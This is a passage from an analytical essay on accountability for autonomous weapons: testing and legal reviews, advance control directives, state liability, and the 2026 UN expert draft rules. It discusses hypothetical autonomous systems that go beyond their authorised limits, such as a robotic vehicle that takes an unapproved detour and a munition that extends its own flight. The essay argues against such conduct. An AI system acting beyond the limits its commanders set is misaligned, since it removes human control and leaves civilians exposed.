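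But testing helps a person control a weapon only if that person knows the results. Suppose a tester finds that the munition sometimes attacks weather radars in dusty air, and reports this in a 400-page document. The lawyer reads a summary and concludes that the munition is lawful with suitable precautions. The three senior officials approve it, and commanders read in the training manual that they should "consider environmental conditions". The commander who expects to answer for an attack on a weather radar has never heard of the fault, and the tester who found it does not expect to answer for an attack she will never hear about. Knowledge is divided in the same way between the programmers and the commanders.

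The senior officials are the most likely to meet the tracing condition. They can demand the full results and refuse approval, and they could surely understand that others may blame them for approving a weapon with a known fault. So the munition might satisfy the 2018 condition as soon as they had read those results, even though the commander would be no better informed. Under secretaries also usually leave office with the president who appointed them, while a weapon may stay in service for decades.

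The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring training on the weapon's limitations. But it does not explicitly require anyone to give commanders the test results, and training material can leave out important details. For example, people in the Army and the Pentagon knew about serious faults in the Patriot system that its crews did not know about.

Outsiders have even less chance of finding out. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make the reviews transparent and limit waivers. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Some secrecy is reasonable because an enemy could exploit a published list of faults, but the Pentagon could name the officials who approved a weapon without describing its weaknesses.

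### What reviewers expect blame for

Reviewers may also learn that caution is the riskier choice for them. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 told officials to treat delays in reviewing requests about counter-drone weapons as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version, issued on 5 November, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

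Delay does carry risks, since unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. But a reviewer who refuses a request is now on record as having caused a risk. Unless approving a dangerous weapon has similar consequences for them, reviewers may come to expect more blame for refusing than for approving. The captain of the *Vincennes* faced similar pressure to fire.

The September memo also sensibly makes the task force a central store of technical data, shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures for counter-drone weapons. A unit that receives a new weapon could then learn what another unit has already discovered about it. Under the corrected memo, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. That helps lawyers, but the soldiers who will fire the weapon also need the findings.

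### Limits that bind, and faults with owners

The findings can be passed to commanders as limits on use. The approval for the munition could allow units to launch it only in dry air, for no more than two hours, and only after staff have checked the area for civilian radars that day. The directive already requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their testing and approval, so these limits would bind them, but that duty has little effect if the approval contains no limits.

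The limits should also cover what happens when the situation changes after launch. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones then attacked unlawfully. An approval could settle in advance whether the drones may search, by requiring them to return or ask for new orders. This would also help settle the commander's responsibility, because she would know what she was authorising.

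In an emergency, a commander may have good reason to exceed the limits. A named superior could allow it and record why, and would then share responsibility for the result.

Someone also needs to be responsible for each known fault. The army could name an officer with the money and authority to repair the fault or restrict the weapon's use, and keep a list of the units that officer has warned. When the officer changes jobs, a successor would have to take over the list.

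The Senate committee's draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they happen more often than disasters. If a weapon locks on to 20 civilian vehicles for every one it hits, investigators could learn about the problem before anyone dies. But a record helps only if someone has to act on it. The analyst's note about the school in Minab, for example, reportedly never reached the target database.

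An army could easily check whether its commanders know what the tests found by asking them, before an exercise, to list the conditions in which their weapon fails and comparing their answers with the test report.

### Using the contract

An army has the most power over a manufacturer before it buys anything. Once it has 10,000 drones and has trained its soldiers to use them, it can hardly threaten to switch suppliers if the company refuses to explain an error. The contract should therefore require the company to hand over error rates for each tested condition, the cases in which the weapon failed, and a description of the training data. It should also give the army the right to test every update before units install it, so that the review would continue throughout the weapon's life.

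The presidential order of June 2026 supports part of this by requiring agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under this rule, the developer in the earlier example could not have sent its new recogniser straight to the front, but somebody in government would still have had to ask about civilian vehicles before approving it.

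The same passage says that no company may have the power to prevent the use of such a system or disable it. A manufacturer therefore could not keep control of a switch that stops the munition from flying in dust, but the army could have one if its own officers controlled it. This is also better for tracing, because someone in the chain of command would make any decision to ignore a tested limit.

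### When approval counts against the operator

More paperwork could make it easier to blame operators. Suppose a weapon has passed its legal review, its controls are officially "readily understandable" and the military has certified that its operators know how to use it. If the weapon then destroys a bus, the military can cite all this as evidence that the weapon was sound and the operator must have made the mistake. Pilots who fly with a certified autopilot are in a similar position.

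This objection is serious, especially for reviews that only record a pass. A finding that "the system is safe when used correctly" may lead an investigator to look for incorrect use. The directive gives operators some protection, because its definition of a weapon's "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. An investigator who followed that definition would have to ask why the design allowed the error.

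Commanders can misuse a legal approval as an excuse. A general who sends a munition into a dust storm may say that the lawyers had cleared it. But if they cleared it only for use in clear, dry air, the approval is evidence against her.

A detailed review can also protect an operator after an accident. If the review records that the army accepted a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, and the operator used the weapon within every stated limit, she can argue that her superiors had accepted the risk of such an accident. She cannot make that argument if the review is secret or omits the failure rate. An operator facing an inquiry should therefore have access to the review and the test results. Before the army uses the weapon's approval against her, it should have to show that she had been told about the relevant fault and had the time and authority to avoid it.

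## Commanders who accept responsibility in advance

A commander can learn from reviews and tests what her weapon does, but they don't establish that she expects to answer for it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposed covering both with an advance control directive, a document in which a commander records what the weapon may do and accepts responsibility for it before deployment.

Devitt had in mind systems that nobody can usefully supervise while they act. A defence against cyberattacks may respond faster than anyone can follow. An underwater drone may cross the ocean so slowly that anyone watching it would stop paying attention. A swarm may contain too many machines to watch at once. In each case, the only time people can think carefully about what the system should do is before it acts.

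### A directive modelled on medicine

Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation, in case they later become unable to decide. Doctors then follow the patient's earlier choice, even if she dies as a result. Devitt thinks a commander could similarly decide in advance what a weapon should do when she can no longer intervene.

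The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The commander trains with the weapon and learns its limits.
2. She works through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They slow down fast events and speed up slow ones until a person can follow each decision.
3. They settle what the weapon may do in each situation, what would trigger it, and what it must never do.
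4. They write its orders and check in simulation that it carries them out properly.
5. The commander signs the directive, and the force deploys the weapon.
6. The weapon records what it does, and the staff use the record to improve the next directive.

The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's aims and attitude to risk. It would also make the manufacturer responsible for the functions it designed and the commander responsible for the behaviour she authorised. This division could be hard to apply. If the imaginary radar-hunting munition mistook an airport's radar for a military one, the manufacturer could blame the commander's list of signals, and she could blame the manufacturer's software for matching them too loosely.

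Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence shows that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what might happen. Devitt replies that a weapon, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. But changing circumstances are at least as big a problem in war, where an enemy tries to cause surprises.

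The number of situations to discuss also grows quickly with each added factor. Suppose the staff consider weather, jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, and distinguish three levels of each. That makes 81 situations (3⁴), which would take just under seven hours to discuss at five minutes each. Seven such factors would make 2,187 situations and take 182 hours. The staff could keep this manageable by forbidding the weapon to attack in any situation they had not discussed, but only if the weapon could recognise such situations.

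The comparison with medicine has another weakness, because a patient's directive concerns her own body, while the people near a radar have not agreed to anything. A commander's informed signature can help show who should answer for an attack on them, but it can't make the attack acceptable the way a patient's consent can make her own treatment acceptable.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) adopt Devitt's phrase but give it a different basis. They start from mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and lets her subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines as such subordinates. They think constant supervision wastes a machine's speed and depends on a radio link that the enemy can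 jam.

In a fictional example from Hepworth and colleagues, a robotic vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to contact him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without his answer, and he approves when he finds out later. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as a success because the vehicle served his wider aim of saving the soldier.

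That is sensible for an ambulance, but it would defeat the purpose of advance acceptance for a weapon. Suppose a commander limits her munition to two hours, and it decides that her wider aim justifies a third hour. She never accepted responsibility for attacks in that hour, and approving them afterwards would not mean she had understood the danger beforehand. A weapon that loses contact should therefore keep to its limits on attacking, even if the mission fails.

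Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability with the military unit as a whole. They argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. The first claim is true, but each person in the chain may have understood too little to meet the tracing condition.

Devitt's version fits that condition better because it ties each deployment to particular people. Whoever signs the directive would need to know the weapon intimately. Devitt also suggests, more tentatively, that the higher commander should understand every directive issued under her command and accept ultimate responsibility.

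### What a signature can do

Suppose an officer receives the directive for the munition at ten in the evening, signs it, and has to launch at six the next morning. If signing alone makes her responsible, an army can make almost anyone responsible, including a junior officer with no real power to refuse. The directive would then create a moral crumple zone before anything had gone wrong.

If a commander's signature only records that she already understands the munition and her own role, she would have been just as responsible without it. The record is then useful only if somebody has checked that it is true. A false record could do harm, because an inquiry might take it as proof that she knew about a fault.

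A signature can also assign duties, which this dilemma leaves out. A doctor who agrees to be on call tonight acquires duties that equally qualified colleagues do not have. Similarly, when several officers understand the munition equally well, a signature can settle which of them must check the intelligence and cancel the launch if something changes. But such an agreement is fair only if the person could have declined and knew roughly what she was agreeing to. It creates a duty to take care, but she does not deserve blame for whatever happens, just as the doctor on call is not to blame for every patient who dies that night.

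### Acceptance that rests on evidence

Fischer and Ravizza's account of taking responsibility, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise it, requires a person's views about her effects on the world and her answerability for them to be "based on the agent's evidence in an appropriate way". The officer who signs without time to read the test results has little evidence about what the munition will do, so her signature does not meet this requirement.

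The case is harder when the manufacturer has deceived the officer. If its brochure says the munition never attacks civilian radars, and she has no reason to doubt this, her belief may be a reasonable response to her evidence, so the evidence requirement alone would not excuse her. She has an excuse because her belief is false and she was in no position to find that out, so she does not understand the weapon as the tracing condition requires.

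An officer under pressure may know exactly how the munition fails and sign only because refusing would end her career. She has evidence that people will blame her if it hits an airport, but not that the blame would be fair. Fischer and Ravizza also hold that coercive threats can excuse people, but most pressure in an army falls short of such threats. We would still expect an officer to give up a promotion rather than launch a weapon that she knew would destroy a hospital. Pressure therefore usually reduces her blame without removing it, and whoever applied the pressure should share the blame.

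Devitt largely agrees, holding that a commander who was coerced, or given only partial information to serve an agenda, is not morally responsible. Similarly, the law on care directives gives more weight to a patient's wishes if she has had good, sustained conversations with medical experts than if she discussed the matter only once. Devitt does not think a signature alone can create responsibility, so it is essential to find out whether the commander really understood.

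Malik and colleagues suggest a way to do this in a proposal for legislators who oversee autonomous cyber weapons. They point out that officials can easily fabricate a written report but would find it much harder to keep a false story consistent under questioning, so they would let legislators question the reviewers in private. They know of no direct test of this idea in the oversight of classified operations, but an army could easily try it with commanders, whose answers would be much better evidence of their understanding than their signatures. Before an officer signed, someone outside her chain of command could ask which civilian radars resemble the ones on her list, and what the munition would do if one of them switched on during the flight.

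### Four tests for a fair acceptance

These arguments suggest four tests of whether it is fair to hold a commander to the responsibility she accepted by signing. The tests draw on Devitt's conditions for responsible command but go further than the 2023 proposal.

| Test | What the commander needs | A sign that the acceptance was unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The weapon's known faults, its error rates and the conditions nobody has tested | She cannot say when the weapon is likely to fail. |
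| Authority | The power to refuse the weapon or narrow its use | Officers who refused lost their posts. |
| Time | Long enough to study the directive and get answers to her questions | She received it the night before. |
| Matching duties | Designers and superiors who must also answer for their part | Hers is the only signature. |

The power to narrow the weapon's use may matter more in practice than the power to refuse it. An officer who can only sign or decline will feel pressure to sign a directive that is mostly sound. If she can also shorten the flight to one hour or move the box away from the airport, she can change the part that worries her. She needs protection for using this power as well. Under the Pentagon's counter-drone memo, a refusal counts as a "risk of inaction", which would make refusing harder.

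An army under attack may be unable to give the officer enough time to check the target area. It could still ask her to launch, but the superior who decided that the situation could not wait should sign for that decision. If the munition then destroyed an airport radar that a longer check would have revealed, the superior would have to explain the haste. The officer would still answer for what she did know, such as an airport she had noticed on the map but not reported.

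The designers would have to sign a statement that they had disclosed every fault they knew about, and tell the commander about any they found later. Her acceptance should lapse when they change the software, since she has accepted responsibility only for the version whose test results she saw.

Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work, and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents. Reusing these documents would save time and preserve what previous commanders had learned. But it would also make it easy for an officer to sign a copy of an old directive without thinking, which is the kind of "box ticking ritual" that Devitt warns against. The questions an officer answers should therefore be about what is different in her mission.

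### What a criminal court would need

Accepting responsibility in advance, even fairly, would not make a commander guilty of a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Article 28, on command responsibility, makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

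Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that these rules leave a gap. Courts can already convict someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians. She thinks they can also convict someone who recklessly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a city, though the wording of Article 30 seems to require more than recklessness. The gap arises when a weapon massacres civilians although nobody intended this or acted recklessly. Command responsibility does not cover this, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot have criminal intent. The commander also can't punish the machine, and may have no warning or no time to stop it.

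Accepting responsibility in advance does not give an officer the knowledge that a criminal conviction may require. Suppose she signs a directive stating that the munition attacks a civilian radar in 1 per cent of missions, and on her first mission it kills a technician at an airport. She knew that this was possible, but not that it would happen. Over 300 missions, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 95 per cent, so a prosecutor might argue that she was aware it would happen in the ordinary course of events. But the law of war tolerates some unintended civilian deaths, so expecting them cannot always be a crime.

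A commander's liability also depends on how much he had to find out. According to Malik and colleagues, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard in the *Blaškić* case. A superior had to have information that put him on notice of crimes, and knowing about just any risk, however low, was not enough. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard for military commanders is broader, so the International Criminal Court could be stricter with a commander who failed to ask.

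Under the *Blaškić* rule, a commander may be legally safer if she never asks about a weapon's faults. An advance control directive would remove this advantage by requiring her to see the test results. If the results showed that the munition attacks weather radars in dust, and she launched it near one in a dust storm, the directive would be strong evidence against her. If the results did not include this fault, the directive would be evidence in her favour. Either way, a court would learn more from the information in the directive than from her acceptance of responsibility.

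Some lawyers would close the gap by making negligence a war crime. Crootof objects that accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a war criminal. She also thinks it would be unjust to punish someone for a weapon's unpredictable behavior.

### Making the state pay

Crootof raises a problem that remains even if an acceptance passes all four tests. A well-trained person may make an informed decision to use a thoroughly tested weapon, and the weapon may still do something that looks like a war crime. Meaningful human control would help identify who was in charge, but that person would not be a criminal.

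Crootof's solution is to hold the state liable. In domestic law, a tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone, for which the victim can claim compensation. She proposes recognising "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state must pay whether or not any individual is guilty. For autonomous weapons the liability would be strict, so the state would pay even if everyone had taken reasonable care, because victims could rarely prove which programmer or officer had been careless and because the state decides which weapons to buy and use.

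Strict liability would also give armies a reason to use dangerous weapons less often. Suppose the munition unlawfully kills one civilian per 100 missions, and the state must pay $1 million in damages for each death. The expected damages are $10,000 per mission. A check that costs $4,000 per mission and halves the deaths would be worth adopting, since it would reduce expected damages by $5,000. If the state were liable only for negligence, it could adopt the check and pay no damages, however many missions it flew. Under strict liability, it would still expect to pay $5,000 in damages for each mission.

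States have shown little interest in international liability of this kind. Crootof thinks they may object to moral blame more than to paying. The United States, for example, offered to compensate the families of the Iran Air Flight 655 victims soon after the shootdown but never admitted fault. A system that clearly separated liability from guilt might therefore be easier for governments to accept.

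Small payments would do little to change how armies behave, because an army may treat civilian deaths as an affordable expense. According to Crootof, the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, a trivial sum compared with the cost of those wars.

The 2016 proposal also covers only violations of the law. If the munition killed the technician in an attack a court considered lawful, the family would receive nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), a later article with the same main title, proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. This would be fairer to victims, who suffer the same loss either way, but governments would probably resist it more because it would apply to every weapon they use.

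State liability would make advance acceptance less dangerous for commanders, because families could receive compensation without an officer being found guilty. But families could be paid without learning who had launched the weapon or why, which Sparrow thought they were entitled to know. A tribunal could require the state to disclose the control directive when it pays, with any military secrets removed. The families would then learn which commander had accepted the risk to their relatives, what she had been told about it, and whether her superiors had signed too.

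## The United Nations draft rules of 2026

Strict reviews and control directives bind only the army that adopts them. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted rules that could apply more widely. The group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

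On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report containing "elements of an instrument". The instrument might become a treaty or only a set of guidelines, and the elements do not yet bind anyone. The diplomats did not write them to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions, so judging them by those conditions is a new use of the conditions.

### Three versions of the text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) set out what the experts had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025. In den Bosch circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The experts then spent a week in Geneva changing it before adopting the final version.

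| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Apparently still prohibited |
| Role of humans | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Required by paragraph 39(c) | Removed |
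| Restriction to military objects | Included | Dropped | Apparently not restored |
| Design and development | Covered by the rules | Covered | References removed |
| Individual accountability | States must ensure it | Included | Apparently kept |

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the removals from the adopted report and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The report also lost a reference to ethical considerations. The provisions marked as apparently kept are consistent with in den Bosch's later summary of the report and with Türkiye's statement hours before the adoption, which cited the paragraphs by number.

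Human Rights Watch, which wanted stricter rules, confirms that the adopted report still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, therefore overstated the change when it reported that wording on human control had dropped out of the text.

Delegates argued at length about the change in word order. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that Israel welcomed "control and human judgment" because the older phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon continuously. The British delegate argued that controls exercised by humans are only part of what lawful use may require.

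Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory partly supports this. Software that keeps the radar-hunting munition inside its box is a form of control even if nobody is watching, provided someone chose the box for good reasons and understood what the munition would do there. Canada accepted the new wording on condition that humans would still determine how much control an attack needs. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "direct or indirect" control could reduce the human role to a procedure, as B. said had happened to the analysts who approved Lavender's targets.

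### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. In den Bosch put on record that what matters is the system's capability, regardless of the purpose engineers designed it for. The munition would therefore count even if nobody is near the radars it usually attacks.

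He also distinguished between a particular formation that military staff have selected and a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. A weapon that searches within a category is still autonomous, so the munition's list of radar signals would not exempt it. The American directive makes a similar distinction.

Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording, "operating together", is looser. A distant sensor or a program that analyses its data might now count as part of the weapon, and the components might change from one attack to the next. This could make legal reviews harder to organise, but the looser wording fits the tracking condition, which also covers the databases and sensors where many mistakes begin.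 Software that only recommends targets for a person to approve would remain outside the definition.

### Limits on effects, place and time

The December text prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also recommended limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. These limits help meet the tracking condition, as separate lanes for cyclists do.

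The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, told the experts that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This position resembles Roorda's view that good planning can be enough, and it allows for fast air defence. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that a human may have no useful way to intervene when a missile is seconds away.

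The draft gives no numbers for any of its limits. The ICRC acknowledged that it set no maximum area or duration, and argued that states must therefore treat all the listed measures as required. Canada did not think states were obliged to apply all of them together. On Canada's reading, an army could restrict either the length of the flight or the size of the area and ignore the other, and each army would still have to decide how much risk to civilians was acceptable.

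By September, in den Bosch's proposals no longer included a reference to the number of attacks, and the ICRC wanted it restored. A cap on that number limits the damage when a weapon misidentifies targets, although it does not make the weapon better at recognizing them. If dust made half of a weapon's choices wrong, the weapon could make about 50 mistakes before anyone reviewed them if it were allowed 100 attacks, but only about five if it were allowed ten.

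In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asked states to restrict these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and become protected again once they get off, so a weapon launched while they are aboard may strike after they have left. A tank is a military objective whatever its current use, so a sensor that can only recognise types of object has a much better chance of tracking whether the target is lawful.

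The ICRC wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. This argument is strong under the tracking condition, because whether a soldier is surrendering can change in a second and may depend on a gesture. Neither the December text nor the July draft included this prohibition.

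### Learning during a mission

Under the December text, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Some version of this clause remained in the draft rules at least until the final evening. Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) allowed autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised.

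The clause would stop a munition from giving itself a third hour of flight or enlarging its box. It might not stop the kind of change that endangered farmers in the earlier example. Suppose a commander tells a drone to attack military vehicles in one valley before noon, and during the flight it learns to treat any covered lorry as military. The valley, the deadline and the permitted type of target are the same, so a government could argue that no parameter has changed. To rule this out, the clause would also have to cover how the weapon recognises its targets and the score it requires before attacking.

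Retraining between missions involves human intervention, so the clause permits it. The December text covered such updates separately by asking states to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. British delegates preferred "material" to terms like "significant", and in den Bosch adopted it throughout his revision of 3 September. Neither word has a numerical threshold, nor does "substantially" in the American directive.

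### Who has to understand the weapon

Several provisions of the December text serve clause (a) of the tracing condition. Under these, states should test weapons in realistic simulations and train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Human Rights Watch does not list training or interfaces among the losses, so those provisions probably survived in some form.

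In December, this part required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. A small amendment in the revision of 3 September weakened it, requiring only that these things "can be understood". According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that understanding is difficult to ensure.

The tracing condition also requires only that someone be in a position to understand, but it applies to a particular person. A weapon's effects "can be understood" in some sense if a tester has described them in a report, even if no commander receives it. The experts could have addressed in den Bosch's concern by requiring states to check what commanders know.

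The drafts do less to satisfy clause (b). The December text affirms that individuals remain responsible for their decisions and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. If armies taught this to everyone involved, it would help engineers as well as commanders see what they may have to answer for. But the training provisions cover instructions and the weapon's abilities, and do not mention each person's own responsibility.

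### Traceability and tracing

The British delegate explained that engineers use "traceability" to mean being able to reconstruct how a system reached its output, including where its data came from. Despite the similar name, this differs from the tracing condition. Traceability is "not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker", she said, according to a United Nations transcript.

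Suppose an autonomous weapon guarding a harbour sinks a fishing boat. Its records include the camera image, the score that triggered the attack, the software version, the source of every training picture and the name of the officer who switched it on. Investigators soon find that the training pictures included no fishing boats with radar masts. The engineers had built the weapon for the open sea and had no reason to expect the navy to put it in a harbour. The officer knew about the fishing boats, but nothing in her training suggested that the weapon might mistake them for attack boats.

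The weapon is traceable because investigators can reconstruct the whole mistake. But it fails the tracing condition if nobody was in a position to put the two facts together before the attack. Conversely, a weapon that keeps no records can meet the tracing condition if a commander understands it thoroughly and accepts that she must answer for it, though her superiors might be unable to prove what she knew.

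Good records can even lead people to blame the wrong person. The harbour weapon's log shows the officer's name beside the time of the attack, but the decision to move a weapon built for the open sea into a harbour may be recorded only in an email, or not at all.

Utrecht University's delegation argued that most of paragraph 39(c) duplicated other parts of the text. For example, a ban on effects that nobody can anticipate already requires predictability, and the rules on testing cover reliability. No other part covered traceability, so the delegation proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon functioned. Its deletion is therefore the most serious of the four. For tracing, the records would also have to show who received the test results and warnings, and who decided where the weapon could be used.

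### Accountability without matching control

The December text says that governments "must ensure individual accountability" when they use autonomous weapons, but only that they "should" provide the training and understandable interfaces that would make it fair to hold an operator accountable. A government could therefore meet every requirement and still put a badly trained soldier on trial for misreading a confusing screen.

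This imbalance probably survived. Türkiye's list of paragraphs containing "must" includes 41 and 42, which seem to be the ones on responsibility and individual accountability. Removing the references to design and development makes matters worse for operators, because it shifts attention from the people who chose a weapon's training data or wrote its criteria to the people who use it. The fatal weaknesses in the Patriot shootdowns included criteria that the crews had not written and missing codes that they could not load.

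Some of the wording does offer protection against unfair blame. People answer for "their decisions", which should exclude decisions that others made, and accountability must follow existing humanitarian law. The December text also required responsibility to be considered over the weapon's whole life, which could lead an inquiry to the designers. During the September talks, a lawyer for the group IHLYI pointed out that programmers and testers in private companies might bear individual responsibility too. But none of these provisions limits a person's blame to what they could have known and prevented.

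A further clause could prohibit states from holding people responsible for effects they could not have foreseen or prevented. It could also require each state, before it uses the weapon, to name someone who is able to foresee and prevent such effects. Without this requirement, everyone would have a reason to stay ignorant. Governments might object that the clause interferes with military discipline, but it would still let them punish an operator who ignored a clear warning.

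### What states and campaigners wanted

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, told the experts that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. On this view, weakening the rules on control also weakens those on accountability. Both the campaign and the ICRC want a binding treaty, and the ICRC considered the July draft a good enough basis for negotiations in 2027.

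The United States told the group on 3 September that the revised draft balanced the different positions well but needed to state the law accurately and distinguish existing legal duties from other recommendations. This concern is reasonable for a country that has not joined every relevant treaty, and it helps explain why terms such as "explainability", which humanitarian law does not use, met resistance. But new weapons can create dangers that older legal terms do not describe precisely. Utrecht University's delegation argued that commanders cannot judge proportionality unless they can predict a weapon's effects.

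Russia went further. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. That would let every army set its own standard for tracking and declare that its weapons meet it.

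### Two more years

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Review Conference in November 2026 would open formal negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including a majority of the convention's members (70). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98 halfway through the conference.

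Majority support was not enough to secure binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's opposition weakened the final agreement, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

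The experts will keep drafting until 2028. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reported that the conference left it to them to recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. In that time they could restore the duties on designers and protect operators from blame for what is outside their control, but any government could still block these changes by objecting.
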